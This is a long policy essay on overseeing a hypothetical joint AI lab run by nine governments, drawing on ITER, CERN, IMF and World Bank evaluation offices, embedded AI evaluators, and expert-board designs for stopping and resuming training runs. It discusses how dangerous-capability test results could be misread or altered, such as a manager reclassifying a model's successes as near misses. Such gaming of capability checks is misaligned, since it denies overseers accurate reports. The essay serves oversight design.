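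A new schedule followed in 2016. An outside committee of 14 found no major issues with it, Physics Today reported, but the project missed it too. The *2023 ITER Annual Report* attributes this to the pandemic, delays in making components that nobody had made before, and faults in the vacuum vessel and cooling pipes. In 2023, ten years after the Madia assessment, Scientific American described internal documents, obtained through a lawsuit, which implied that insiders were again expecting much longer delays and higher costs than the official figures showed.

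| When | Expected start of operation | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | €5 billion |
| Early 2014 | 2020 | At least €16 billion |
| 2023, under the 2016 schedule | 2025 | More than €20 billion |
| 2024 | 2034 | About €5 billion more |

The last two dates aren't quite comparable, because the 2016 schedule would have begun with a brief test of an incomplete machine, while the new one starts with a phase of real research, according to Barabaschi (2025), the current director-general. He also reports good progress in bringing the cooling and power systems into service. ITER is still under construction in 2026.

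### Reviews as a routine

The US Department of Energy's Office of Science assesses its projects through periodic independent reviews, according to the Fusion Energy Sciences Advisory Committee's *The 2014 Committee of Visitors (COV) Report* (2014). In June 2002, the month in which Aymar reported to CERN's Council, two such review committees looked at American contributions to the same collider. The Department of Energy/National Science Foundation's *Review Committee Report on the Technical, Cost, Schedule, and Management Review* (2002) records that one of them examined a detector at the request of the officials who oversaw the American share.

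The Department of Energy/National Science Foundation's *Mini-Review Report on the U.S. LHC Accelerator Project* (2002), based on a two-day review of the American accelerator parts, puts the project at 75% complete against a planned 81%. On a budget of $110 million, that is very roughly $6.6 million of work behind schedule, a delay small enough and found early enough to fix.

Aymar's committee needed five months, partly because it had a much larger project to examine and partly because it was starting from nothing. People who review a project regularly can concentrate on what has changed since the last review. The nine governments have ten days, which is enough for a two-day review but not for a five-month one.

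Familiarity makes reviewers less independent, though. Of the eight people on that accelerator committee, three came from other national laboratories, but two managed the work under review for the government.

In August 2013, the department's reviewers concluded that the American share of ITER, which the project office expected to cost $3.9 billion, was more likely to cost between $4 billion and $6.5 billion. According to GAO, the department then gave Congress that range as its best estimate. Four of the ten outside experts GAO interviewed thought the range was too high.

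CERN has since made outside cost reviews routine. CERN (2016) asked the team reviewing two upgrade projects to present its findings by the end of the third day and deliver a final report within the next four weeks.

### Do regular reviews reduce overruns?

The evidence that regular reviews help is thin. In 2009, US congressional auditors took the Department of Energy's Office of Science off their list of government programmes at high risk of waste and mismanagement, but kept the department's nuclear weapons and nuclear clean-up work on it. The office's regular reviews may have helped, but accelerators are also easier to plan than the clean-up of a contaminated weapons site, and an office that reviews its projects carefully probably manages them carefully in other ways.

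Reviews can't remove causes of trouble that lie outside the project under review. The estimated cost of the American share of ITER started at $1.1 billion and more than tripled under the Department of Energy's oversight, partly because the international schedule kept slipping.

Comparing reviewed projects with unreviewed ones could also make useful reviews look harmful. Suppose 20 projects in 100 would run 60% over budget and the other 80 would run 10% over. An agency reviews only the 20 troubled projects, and the reviews cut their overruns to 40%. The reviewed projects' overruns are still four times as large as the others', even though the reviews reduced them by a third.

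If reviews lead governments to cancel the worst projects, the surviving projects will look well managed even if the reviews did nothing to improve them. Agencies also reset budgets after a bad review, which makes overruns look smaller. By 2015, the James Webb Space Telescope's overrun was much smaller when measured against its latest budget than against its 2008 budget. A fair study would measure overruns against the first approved budget, include cancelled projects, and choose at random which projects to review.

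### Dates, access and a direct report

The three crisis reviews give better evidence of how to find trouble than of how to prevent it. Fixed dates helped, because nobody at CERN could put off Aymar's report until after the governments had approved the new plans it was supposed to inform. A fixed date also means that a review is not an accusation. But a deadline can be too tight, as Casani's panel found when it ran out of time to make its own estimate.

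Access to working staff mattered more. Aymar's committee met people at every level of CERN, saw any staff member who had something to say, and listened to unofficial contacts. Casani's panel conducted 66 interviews, according to the American Institute of Physics. Headquarters told the panel it had given the project everything it asked for, while the project's managers said they had never had enough money. A panel that had spoken to only one side would have believed that side's account. At ITER, staff already had realistic schedules on their computers.

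The reviewers also reported to people who could act. Aymar's report went to CERN's Council, and Casani's (2010) went to NASA's Administrator. NASA headquarters saw a draft a week before the final version, so it could correct errors but also ask for softer wording. The nine governments could also let their lab's management see a draft early if the council received it at the same time.

None of this helps if the council then does nothing, as ITER's governments showed after 2011. An expert group on the cost of large research facilities insisted that project leaders act on outside evaluations as well as commission them (European Commission, 2018).

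### Where cost and danger differ

The nine-government lab could borrow, almost unchanged, the idea of tracking postponed work. Suppose its staff had planned 40 safety tests before this stage of training and have finished 30. Any delegate can see that the lab has put off a quarter of the work, just as the James Webb team put off theirs. Rosenbacke and colleagues' review debt is a similar measure. But the staff could improve the number by doing the easy tests first, and it measures how much testing they have done rather than how dangerous the system is.

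A budget shortfall is much easier to measure than the risks of a training run. Casani's panel could add the cost of known problems to NASA's budget and show in dollars how far short the budget fell. A reviewer can't combine the 22 near misses with the score of 31 without first deciding what each one means. It also became clear over time that the panel had been too optimistic, whereas a training run that ends without disaster proves little.

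Aymar's committee could tell the governments quite precisely what was wrong with CERN's accounts, but in the same review its confidence in the collider relied on expert judgment. Nine days after the collider started in 2008, a faulty electrical connection between two magnets put it out of action for more than a year.

ITER's two-year review cycle would also be far too slow for an AI model. The governments would have to schedule reviews by training stage instead of by date, and pause the run at each stage until the reviewers had reported.

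## Evaluators who report to the board, not to management

CERN's governments had to find reviewers after they learned that the money was short, whereas the IMF and the World Bank have permanent ones. Each has an independent evaluation office inside the organisation that judges its work and reports to the board of member governments instead of to management.

### What the rules guard against

The IMF set up its Independent Evaluation Office in 2001, after years of criticism of its handling of crises in Russia, Asia and Latin America. The office's *Terms of Reference* prohibit most of the ways management could soften a report.

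| Rule | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| The Board appoints the director and can dismiss them at any time | Management choosing or removing its own critic |
| The director serves one term of six years, which the Board can extend by a year at most | A director who goes easy on the people who decide on a second term |
| The director can't join the IMF's regular staff afterwards | A director who hopes for a job there |
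| The director picks the office's staff, most of them from outside the IMF | Evaluators who share the staff's assumptions |
| The director proposes the budget and the Board approves it | Management starving the office of money |
| The director has a right to information from management and staff, except what lawyers must keep confidential | Management deciding what the evaluators see |
| The office alone writes its reports, and the IMF normally publishes them promptly | Management rewriting or burying a bad report |

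These rules protect the office from management better than they protect it from the Board. In October 2022 the Board chose one of its own members, Pablo Moreno, as director, according to *IMF's Independent Evaluation Office appoints new director and releases 2023 work plan* (2022) by the Bretton Woods Project, a British group that monitors both institutions. A former Board member knows how the Board works, but he may have to evaluate decisions he voted for.

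The ban on later jobs covers only the director. Evaluators who come from the IMF's staff can usually go back, and outsiders can apply to the IMF after three years in the office. In the first outside review of the office, *Report of the External Evaluation of the Independent Evaluation Office*, Lissakers, Husain and Woods (2006) worried that evaluators hoping for IMF jobs would be cautious in their criticism. They recommended a waiting period of at least a year or two. But they didn't want to ban transfers altogether, because the World Bank's evaluators had tried that and dropped it when they couldn't attract the best mid-career people.

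The office had difficulty recruiting. In the panel's survey, only 11% of IMF staff thought that working there would help their careers, and 60% of senior staff thought it wouldn't. A joint lab would find it even harder to recruit evaluators, because few people can judge a large training run and most of them might one day want to work at the lab.

The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group is much larger than the IMF's office. Its head also reports directly to the Board and oversees about 115 people, according to a World Bank job notice. In 2015, an outside panel recommended that the head serve a single five-year term and never work elsewhere in the Bank, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group* (2017). The Bretton Woods Project's *Guide to the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office* (2015) put the Group's budget at 1.2% of the Bank's, compared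 with 0.5% for the IMF's office.

For a lab that spends €200 million a year, those shares come to €2.4 million and €1 million. The smaller sum might pay for a handful of engineers, but it wouldn't also buy many processor hours, which evaluators need to repeat a test rather than just read about it.

### How management got round them

In April 2002, less than a year after the office opened, the IMF's managing director told staff in a memo that they didn't have to give the office certain documents, including messages between him and his deputies and his confidential exchanges with senior government officials. The Board's evaluation committee recommended that the Board welcome the memo.

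The restriction mattered when the office studied the IMF's role in Argentina's 2001 financial collapse. The evaluators said they learned only by chance that Argentina had promised to discuss a different economic policy if its reserves fell below a certain level. They mentioned this only indirectly, because they weren't supposed to know about it. Management told Lissakers and colleagues that no such understanding existed.

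The panel also found that the Argentina report's summary of what went wrong had shifted its focus between the draft and the final version, from misjudgments by the IMF's staff and management to those of the Argentine authorities. Management could comment on the draft but not insist on changes, yet the panel concluded that the office had accommodated management's sensitivities. A council could discourage this by asking to see both versions.

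The panel wasn't fully independent either. Its chair had sat on the IMF's Board when the Board created the office, as the panel disclosed in a footnote. Its report came out only in June 2006, after the IMF had finished its annual consultation with Argentina, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Independence of IMF's evaluation arm questioned* (2006).

### Why the IMF didn't warn of the financial crisis

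*IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, shows what such evaluators can do. It covers mainly 2004 to 2007. It assesses whether the IMF noticed the weaknesses that made a crash possible and warned its members about them, and it doesn't fault the IMF for failing to predict the crash itself.

The evaluators read internal and public documents and interviewed staff, Board members, national officials and people at private financial firms. They then looked for findings on which separate sources agreed, and discarded unusual views that no other evidence supported. Discarding such views is sensible in most studies, but awkward in a study of why an organisation had ignored its dissenters.

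The IMF's main message was still optimistic in April 2007. It had praised light regulation in the United States and advised other rich countries to follow the American and British approaches. In August 2005 its chief economist, Raghuram Rajan, said publicly that a loss of confidence could freeze lending between banks, but nobody followed this up. One Board member said in 2005 that the staff's favourable assessment described "the calm before the storm", and another compared Iceland to a hedge fund before the country's banks failed. Neither remark changed the IMF's message. So even delegates who warn of a danger may achieve nothing if the staff keep writing the reports as before.

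The evaluators blamed groupthink, the tendency of a close-knit group not to question its basic premises. Most of the staff were macroeconomists who believed that markets would discipline banks and that crises were unlikely in rich countries. They were also sometimes in awe of the American and British authorities, which the evaluators called a possible case of intellectual capture. The staff had ignored or misread much of the data they had, so the evaluators did not consider a lack of data the core problem. If so, the experts' judgment failed, and a council can't fix that by demanding more documents.

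Some staff had doubts but kept quiet. Several senior people said that expressing strong contrary views could "ruin one's career", while colleagues who conformed and turned out to be wrong suffered no penalty. Many staff also expected management to side with the largest member countries in any dispute, and one remarked that "you're owned by these governments". Governments would also own a joint lab, and its staff might keep quiet about a danger because those governments are eager for the model. The council would then be uninformed because of the pressure its own members had created.

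The IMF had built a tool for finding countries at risk of a crisis, but used it only on emerging economies. Run on data from September 2007, it gave a medium or high vulnerability rating to every emerging economy that later asked for an IMF programme. Some senior staff said it would have been uncomfortable to tell rich countries that the IMF was adding them to the exercise. In 2009 staff calculated that a new version would have flagged the United States, Britain and Iceland using data available in 2006, although they had designed that version with hindsight.

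The managing director said he broadly endorsed the report's ideas and called the failure humbling. In their formal reply (IMF 2011), staff accepted the thrust of the recommendations but disputed the diagnosis. They called groupthink "as much a description as an explanation". Most financial experts of every background had missed the crisis, they argued, and the few economists the report credited with foreseeing it had much the same training as IMF staff, so hiring a wider range of people might not have helped. They also said the report gave too little weight to the lack of data on banks, and that a habit of stressing risks would produce more false alarms.

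The point about groupthink is a good one, because the label is easy to apply after a failure and doesn't help a board decide which consensus to distrust next time. But the evidence about careers doesn't depend on that label, and a delegate can act on it without knowing any economics, for example by asking when the lab last promoted someone who had disagreed with management.

### Do boards act on what they are told?

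Much of what the evaluators reported in 2011 had been raised before, and the Board had known about some of the weaknesses for years. The evaluators listed reviews from the previous 15 years that had found similar problems. One of these, the McDonough report of 2005, described departments that set their own priorities and didn't work together.

The outside panels that review the evaluation office have repeatedly found weak follow-up on its recommendations. In 2006 Lissakers and colleagues credited the office with some specific changes, such as better analysis of whether countries could bear their debts, but found little sign that management and the Board followed up its recommendations systematically. The Board took an active interest in which topics the office studied, but was then "surprisingly passive". It let management, whom the reports criticised, decide when the Board would discuss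 them and handle most of the follow-up.

Further panels reported in 2013 and 2018. *Managing Risks through Transparent Accountability* (García-Silva, Sembene and Jin, 2024), the fourth panel's report, noted that weak follow-up had been a recurring theme of all three earlier reviews. The IMF's *Terms of Reference for the Fourth External Evaluation* (2023) say that those reviews had led to many changes in follow-up procedures. These statements can both be true if the IMF kept improving its procedures but the recommendations still had too little effect. The fourth panel didn't check whether the IMF had carried out particular recommendations, and only about 10 to 15% of the people it surveyed replied, so its report can't show how large the problem is.

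García-Silva and colleagues wanted the office to have a formal say on whether management's plans still matched what the Board had endorsed. The IMF (2024) responded with a plan covering six areas, including follow-up.

Turnover probably explains some of the Board's passivity. The 2024 panel wants the office to finish its full evaluations within 18 months, and in 2007 the median IMF director served 23 months. A director with that tenure who asked for a study six months into the job would have left before it arrived. The successor gets a critical report on events that happened before they joined, with a management plan attached, and it is easiest to approve both.

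The nine governments could make it harder to leave an agreed repair undone. CERN's Council froze part of the budget until it had seen new plans. A joint lab's council could decide that the next large run can't start if management misses the deadline for a repair. The council would need no expertise to enforce this rule, provided that someone other than management confirms the repair.

### What the World Bank's evaluators missed

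*Doing Business* was an annual World Bank ranking of 190 countries by how easy they made it to run a company. Governments cared a great deal about their rank. In June 2020 someone inside the Bank reported irregularities in the data. The Bank stopped publication, and its internal auditors found improper changes to the figures for four countries. In the 2018 edition, China had ranked 78th when it should have been 85th. The other changes were to the figures for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition.

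The law firm WilmerHale investigated and reported to the World Bank's Board in September 2021. It concluded that staff had changed China's data under pressure from aides to the Bank's president and from its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, while the Bank was seeking more capital from its members. The Bank ended the ranking that month. Georgieva, who by then headed the IMF, rejected the findings about her. The IMF's Board reviewed them and said it had full confidence in her.

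The Bank's evaluation office had studied *Doing Business* in 2008 and sensibly advised the team to collect data from more people and to disclose changes to published figures. But evaluators who check every few years whether a programme works have to take most of its data as given. They are unlikely to notice a few numbers changing in the last weeks before publication, especially when the people asking for the changes are in charge. It took an internal report, which is fire-alarm oversight, and then investigators with access to emails to uncover the changes.

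A lab's evaluators could make the same mistake with the break-in test. They might examine its 100 tasks and rightly call it a good test, without learning that the model had completed 35 and that a manager had asked the testers to reclassify four successes as near misses. A permanent log of every score change, with a name and a reason for each, would reveal this and cost less than another evaluation.

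### Outsiders inside AI companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to an AI developer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to accepting such evaluators. That September, the news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to match the commitment. OpenAI's agreements of 16 November with four outside assessors made part of this promise contractual.

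The IMF's rules are a useful standard for judging contracts between AI companies and embedded evaluators. Only the IMF's Board, not its management, can dismiss the head of its evaluation office. An embedded evaluator, by contrast, depends on an agreement with the company it is assessing. If it publishes something embarrassing, the company may be less willing to renew the agreement, and the evaluator knows this while writing.

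The second difference is in what the evaluators can publish. Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's assessors, needs the company's confirmation or independent proof before it can publish what employees tell it. The IMF's evaluators don't need management to confirm what staff tell them, though they must keep the names of confidential sources secret and need a member country's consent to disclose anything its officials told the IMF in confidence. Under Apollo's terms, the IMF's evaluators would have struggled to publish the remark about ruined careers, because management would have had little reason to confirm it and nobody can independently prove what a person is afraid to say.

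An evaluator that takes no money from a lab can still depend on it for access. The research group METR says it took no payment from OpenAI for its review of the attack on Hugging Face. It is funded by donations, including about $17 million that it announced in 2024 from the Audacious Project, which brings together large donors. But it has accepted free access to models and computing credits from AI companies, and it needs OpenAI's cooperation to study the company's newest models. Relying on donations could also bias an evaluator towards alarm, because many people who fund research on AI risk are already worried about it.

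The best evidence on payment comes from an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just under the legal limit when the real figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and remeasured some of the emissions as a check. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report illegal emissions as legal, and the factories then polluted less.

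The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the payment alone mattered. Measuring smoke from a chimney a second time is also much easier than checking a judgment about a near miss. But a council could copy most of the experiment's design by choosing assessors itself and paying them from the members' contributions. Random assignment would help less, because there may be only a handful of qualified teams.

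The White House accord of 29 September 2026 takes a more familiar approach. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

American law on financial audits shows what a stronger version might require. Since 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has made a committee of the board, not management, responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing a listed company's auditor. But a company's directors answer to its shareholders, who may want the model released as much as management does. In a joint lab the shareholders are the governments, so the auditor would answer to owners who have to worry about the public. Financial auditors also have detailed accounting standards to work from. An AI auditor who checks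 only whether a company followed its own rules could give a clean report on a dangerous run if those rules were too weak.

### Before the vote or after it

The IMF's office mostly evaluates past decisions, and its rules require it to avoid interfering with current operations. This has caused disagreement from the start. Some senior officials wanted it to stay away from countries with a current IMF loan, and Lissakers and colleagues replied that the stakes were highest in those cases. The 2024 panel wanted some evaluations to start early enough for the IMF to change course, and the IMF's *The Chair's Summing Up* (2024) records that most Board members supported considering the idea.

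Even an early evaluation would be far too slow for the nine governments. The 2024 panel's target of 18 months is about 55 times the ten days they have. They also can't use a rule against interfering with operations, because they are voting on whether to interfere. They need someone to assess the run before the vote.

That assessor has to be in the lab before anything goes wrong. A team that has followed the training from the start would already know about the earlier score of 12. It could spend the first two days rerunning the 22 near misses with a different answer format, and send its findings to the delegates at the same time as management sends the forty-page paper. The governments could adopt the IMF's rules on appointment, budget, access and later employment almost unchanged, but they would have to add a guaranteed share of the lab's processors and a right to send the council reports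 without management's approval.

Such a team would gradually acquire a stake in its own advice. After telling the council that three runs were safe, it would be embarrassed to report that the first was a mistake. Other people should therefore review its past work, perhaps a small outside panel every year or two. They could check how often later tests contradicted the team's assessments, and in which direction. If the lab can afford only one of the two at first, it should start with the team, because the panel will have nothing to review until the team has built up a record.

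## Government advisers, or a board of experts that decides

An assessment team inside the lab can tell the nine governments that the score of 31 may really be 53, but someone still has to decide how to respond. The governments could hire advisers and make the decision themselves, or they could delegate it to a board of experts who can evaluate the evidence without advisers.

### Three written designs

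The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, would leave the decision with governments. CFG's *Building CERN for AI* describes a European lab whose board has one political representative per member country, and perhaps a European Commission seat to break ties. Each country's voting power would depend partly on its investment, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. CFG wants political representatives on the board instead of scientists because AI is becoming geopolitical, and it thinks a board that looked neutral would invite covert influence.

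Two boards of independent experts would advise the representatives. One, the Scaling and Deployment Board, would propose the big decisions about scaling up or releasing models, and the representatives would approve or refuse them. This would take control of the agenda away from management, but the representatives would still be voting on proposals they couldn't have written. The same experts would help write and enforce the lab's safety framework and audit the lab's compliance with it, so they would partly be auditing their own work.

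Hastings-Woodhouse would let experts decide. In her hypothetical US project, Congress would give a civilian board of technical experts the legal power to permit or forbid training at a new scale and particular internal uses of a finished model. The board would have the same access to data centres, information and staff as on-site contractors. The president could halt a run at once. If staff had stopped a run, the board would have the final say on resuming it, by a supermajority vote.

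Hastings-Woodhouse wants a board of experts to have binding power, partly because of the Interim Committee, which advised the American president in 1945 on nuclear energy and the use of the atomic bomb. The committee consulted a panel of four physicists who weren't full members and whose recommendations bound nobody. She says the panel existed partly to appease worried scientists. Her model for appointments is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees American nuclear weapons sites. It has up to five members, all respected experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The Department of Energy has to respond to this board's recommendations but may reject them. A council could take the same middle course by promising to give written reasons whenever it overrules its advisers.

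The last design is a draft treaty to limit AI development worldwide, so it doesn't concern a lab. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, and a technical body under a director-general. If waiting would be a security risk, the director-general could change the limits on computing power immediately. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it, and any member could refuse. The technical body could also pause a training run that showed worrying abilities.

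| | CFG | Hastings-Woodhouse | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes | Independent experts | The project's technical teams | The director-general |
| Who advises | Two expert boards | Teams for risk monitoring and internal audit | The technical body's divisions |
| Who decides | National representatives | A board of technical experts | The technical body at first, then the council |
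| Who can block | Representatives with enough of the weighted votes | A minority of the board, or the president | Any council member |

Scher and colleagues give each council member a veto over the technical body's decisions. Read literally, that lets either country cancel a pause. Rivals might not sign without such a veto, but in the nine-government lab it would let the least cautious government restart a run on its own. A joint lab that adopted the veto should let a single government block a decision to resume a run, but not a decision to stop one.

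### The right to be wrong

Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, has spent much of his career studying a similar problem, the relation between elected leaders and generals. In *Civil-Military Relations in the United States* (2021), an article the US National Defense University uses to teach senior officers, he and the historian Richard Kohn argue that civilians "have a right to be wrong". Civilians have authority because voters choose them and can remove them, however poor their judgment of military matters. In *Right or Wrong?* (2025), Feaver calls this the principal norm for democracies and acknowledges that it strains the professionals.

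By this argument, leaders are also entitled to hear workable versions of the option they prefer, even when the experts are sure it is a bad one. If a delegate favors going back to an earlier version of the model, the staff owe her a proper account of what that would involve. Leaders in turn have to listen to unwelcome advice.

People disagree about how far governments should defer to expert advice. Feaver's *The Right to Be Right* examines President George W. Bush's decision in late 2006 to send more troops to Iraq. "Professional supremacists" think the main danger in wartime is civilians who micromanage the military and don't give it an adequate voice, while "civilian supremacists" want elected leaders to direct the important decisions even when officers object. But distinguished officers gave Bush conflicting advice about sending the troops, so he could not have settled the question by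 deferring to the experts. AI researchers disagree at least as much about the risk of a catastrophe from AI.

Feaver writes about a single country, and his argument is weaker for a joint lab. If eight governments outvote the ninth, voters in the ninth country can't remove the ministers responsible. People in countries outside the lab have no vote, although a stolen model could harm them just as badly. An expert board wouldn't solve this, since nobody would have elected its members.

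### When voters can't correct the mistake

After President Obama's speech on Afghanistan in June 2011, a commentary carried by WVIA (2011), a public broadcaster in Pennsylvania, applied the same principle. It argued that Obama might be wrong, that this might be evident to everyone by the following autumn, and that it would then be up to the voters. This works for mistakes that people can see and that a new government can reverse. If the council resumes the run and someone steals the finished model, replacing the ministers in an election won't get the model back.

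If a mistake can't be corrected later, the decision has to be right the first time, and people who understand the 22 near misses are more likely to get it right than nine diplomats. Experts with fixed terms also don't have to explain to a finance minister why expensive processors are idle. But when a decision can't be undone, it matters more that the people who will live with it have a say.

The case for a board also assumes that governments can find the right experts. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that expertise in the large-scale risks of AI is much less well established than expertise in nuclear safety. She cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom hadn't heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk. Their familiarity with these concepts strongly predicted their views of the risk. She would therefore choose board members for their knowledge of catastrophic risk rather than their publications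 in machine learning. A government that wanted faster progress would probably choose differently, so part of the political argument would move from the vote to the appointments.

A joint lab could require both an expert board and the council to agree before a run resumes. Suppose each, deciding alone, would wrongly approve 20% of dangerous runs and wrongly refuse 20% of safe ones. If their mistakes are independent, together they approve only 4% of dangerous runs but refuse 36% of safe ones. That is a good exchange when a needless stop delays work by a few weeks and a wrong approval could be irreversible, but a bad one for ordinary business. If the council's delegates copy the board's vote, both figures go back to 20%.

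### How large a risk, and whether to accept it

The vote on the stopped run combines a technical question with a value judgment. The technical question is how likely it is that the answer format lowered the model's score, which would put the true score over the limit. The value judgment is how high this chance may be before the run has to stay stopped.

Hastings-Woodhouse draws on a 1983 report in which the US National Research Council urged officials to distinguish clearly between assessing a risk and managing it. Assessment means describing the danger as accurately as possible, and management means weighing it against the drawbacks of avoiding it. The council didn't recommend giving the two tasks to separate staff, who might then communicate less. She would still separate the staff, with one team that only estimates risk.

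But while she wants to confine her expert board to technical safety as far as possible, she would also have it set the acceptable level of risk. She mentions the American rule that a reactor's design must keep the expected frequency of a large core meltdown below one in 10,000 years. Engineers can estimate whether a design meets that limit, but they have no special knowledge of whether society should tolerate one meltdown in 10,000 years or one in 100,000.

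Suppose the nine governments have already settled the second question by agreeing that a run may resume only if there is less than a 5% chance that the model is over the limit. After the test, the experts put the chance at 30%, so the run stays stopped and no delegate has to interpret a near miss. The testers then repeat the 22 attempts with a different answer format, the model completes only three of them, and the experts lower their estimate to 2%. The governments can now let the run resume.

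Under CFG's design, the experts would turn that estimate into a proposal for the governments to vote on. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's, the experts would vote themselves, using their own limit. The draft treaty lets the director-general tighten limits for thirty days. If the lab's technical body could stop a run for the same period, the testers would have three times as long as the council has now.

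An expert's wishes can still affect the estimate. *Risk Friction* (2017), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes how civilian leaders accused American commanders of exaggerating the number of troops an operation would need, to make it look too costly to attempt. An expert who wants the run stopped could likewise report a 4% chance as 8%. One who wants it resumed could report 8% as 4%, much as the auditors in Gujarat reported emissions just under the legal limit. If the governments kept their limit secret until the experts had committed to a figure, an expert who wanted to distort the estimate wouldn't know how far to move it.

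In *The Irony of American Civil-Military Relations*, Feaver (2015) doubts that anyone can fix the boundary between the two kinds of question in advance. James Golby thought officers should judge whether an option is feasible and civilians should choose the ends. Feaver replied that new technology keeps blurring the old lines, and that civilians decide case by case where to draw them. The delegates should be free to ask how the experts arrived at 30%. But if they can also change the limit after seeing the estimate, an impatient council can raise it from 5% to 35% and call the run acceptable. The founding agreement could require a larger majority for raising the limit while a run is stopped.

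### Where the advisers would come from

Hoos and Irgens, who lead an association of European AI laboratories, give six reasons for CERN's success, one of which is that each country has both a scientific and a political delegate. The two delegates share one vote, so they have to settle any disagreement beforehand, and the other countries may never hear the scientist's concerns. In the nine-government lab, the scientific delegates could send their estimates to the whole council before anyone discusses the vote.

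CERN's Council included scientists, but the missing 850 million francs still went unnoticed for years, because being good at physics doesn't make someone good at reading accounts. A professor of AI who has never tested a large model for dangerous abilities could have a similar gap in expertise. Good candidates are also harder to find in AI than in physics. Most European countries have physicists who have worked at CERN, while the people who have trained the largest AI models mostly work for a few companies.

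A national AI security institute could supply some of them. Britain set up the first in 2023 to test advanced models. Staff who have tested several companies' models might know whether stopping one step from the end is usually a formatting problem. In early 2025, CFG praised the British institute for working like "a startup within government", and contrasted it with the EU's AI Office, which had struggled to attract well-known leaders and technical staff. But such an institute serves one government, so the other eight would be relying on an agency whose minister has a view on how the vote should go.

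Pay is part of the difficulty. CFG notes that public bodies often have rigid salary scales, and it wants a legal form that would let the lab pay market salaries. If only the lab can pay them, it will hire away the governments' best advisers. But the same governments fund both the lab and the advisers, and could put the advisers on the lab's pay scale. Nine advisers at €300,000 each would cost €2.7 million a year, or 1.35% of the budget of a lab that spends €200 million. That is close to the share the World Bank was spending on its evaluators.

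Advisers and delegates also need security clearance before the test, because a background check could easily take longer than ten days. An adviser who has read the secret record might be able to tell an uncleared delegate that she objects, but not why. The governments should grant these clearances themselves, because management could otherwise keep out its critics. CFG would have two classes of membership, and only full members would vote and see the most sensitive work. At least no country would then vote on a model its advisers aren't allowed to examine.

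Small countries may not find an adviser at any salary. Suppose only three of the nine governments have one, each adviser has a 70% chance of diagnosing the near misses correctly, and a simple majority decides. The result then depends on how the other six governments vote.

| What the other six governments do | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| Each finds an equally good adviser | 90% |
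| Each guesses | 66% |
| All follow the majority of the three advisers | 78% |
| All follow a shared secretariat that is right 80% of the time | 80% |

The six smaller countries could share a secretariat, a small technical office that they pay for together. This would be much better than guessing and much cheaper than six separate advisers. But the six hold a majority of the nine votes, so the secretariat would in effect decide alone. It should therefore send its findings to all nine governments early enough for the three larger countries' advisers to challenge them.

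The table also assumes the advisers make their mistakes independently. If they all work from the staff's forty-page paper, nine of them may be little better than one. Advisers who spend years around the lab can drift toward its view, just as delegates can.

### Who judges the adviser?

An obvious objection is that a government that can't judge the lab's staff can't judge its own adviser either. She too has aims of her own, and anyone hired to check her would also need checking.

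The objection is correct for any single piece of advice, but an adviser who knows no more than the staff can still help if her interests differ from theirs. In Crawford and Sobel's model, advice becomes more precise as the adviser's bias shrinks, and someone whose career doesn't depend on the run will usually be less biased than the people conducting it. A government can also replace an adviser far more easily than a council can replace a research team.

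An adviser also doesn't have to be right every time. Suppose 20 of every 100 papers from the staff contain a serious mistake. A good adviser catches 12 of the 20 and wrongly objects to eight of the 80 sound papers, so 60% of her objections are justified. A poor adviser catches only two and also objects to eight sound papers, so only 20% of his objections are justified, which is no better than objecting at random. But both may sound equally confident, and a delegate who has heard one briefing from each can't tell which adviser is better.

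The delegate could tell a good adviser from a poor one by testing the candidates. Another country's institute could take ten old test reports, plant a serious mistake in each, and ask the candidates to find them. A good adviser who catches 60% of such mistakes would find at least four about 95% of the time, while a poor adviser who catches 10% would do so about 1% of the time. The delegate can count the results herself and confirm each mistake by comparing the altered report with the original. She still has to trust the institute's judgment that the mistakes were serious.

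Such a test covers only mistakes that somebody has thought of, so it can't show whether an adviser would notice a new kind of failure. Candidates who know they are sitting an exam will also read more carefully than usual. The institute could reduce this second problem by slipping altered reports into the advisers' ordinary work. Governments could also have two advisers argue against each other and listen to the debate.

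The objection is more serious for a board with binding power. A government that loses faith in an adviser can ignore her at the next vote, but if it loses faith in a board whose members have fixed terms, it may have to wait years or renegotiate the founding agreement. A new lab could therefore start by letting its experts block the restart of a stopped run, while still requiring the council's vote to approve one. After a few years, once the governments had seen how many planted mistakes the experts caught, they could consider letting the experts approve restarts alone.

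## Opposing experts before a lay decision-maker

American juries often have to choose between experts hired by opposing sides, even when they can't follow the experts' work. The nine delegates could likewise hear management's case for resuming the stopped run and a second team's case against resuming it. Neither side would be neutral, and the delegates would understand little of what either said about the near misses, but each side would have a reason to expose what the other left out.

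### When silence gives the answer away

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied parties who give a decision-maker verifiable information, so they can withhold facts but can't forge them. Under some conditions, the decision-maker doesn't need a second party.

Suppose the council knows that the staff also ran the break-in test two weeks before the model scored 31. A high earlier score would be good news for the staff, because it would mean that the model was improving slowly. They would therefore show a score of 30, so if they show nothing, the council can infer that the score was lower. Staff with a 29 would then show it too, to keep the council from suspecting something worse, and the same reasoning applies to 28 and every number below. The council ends up treating silence as the worst possible score.

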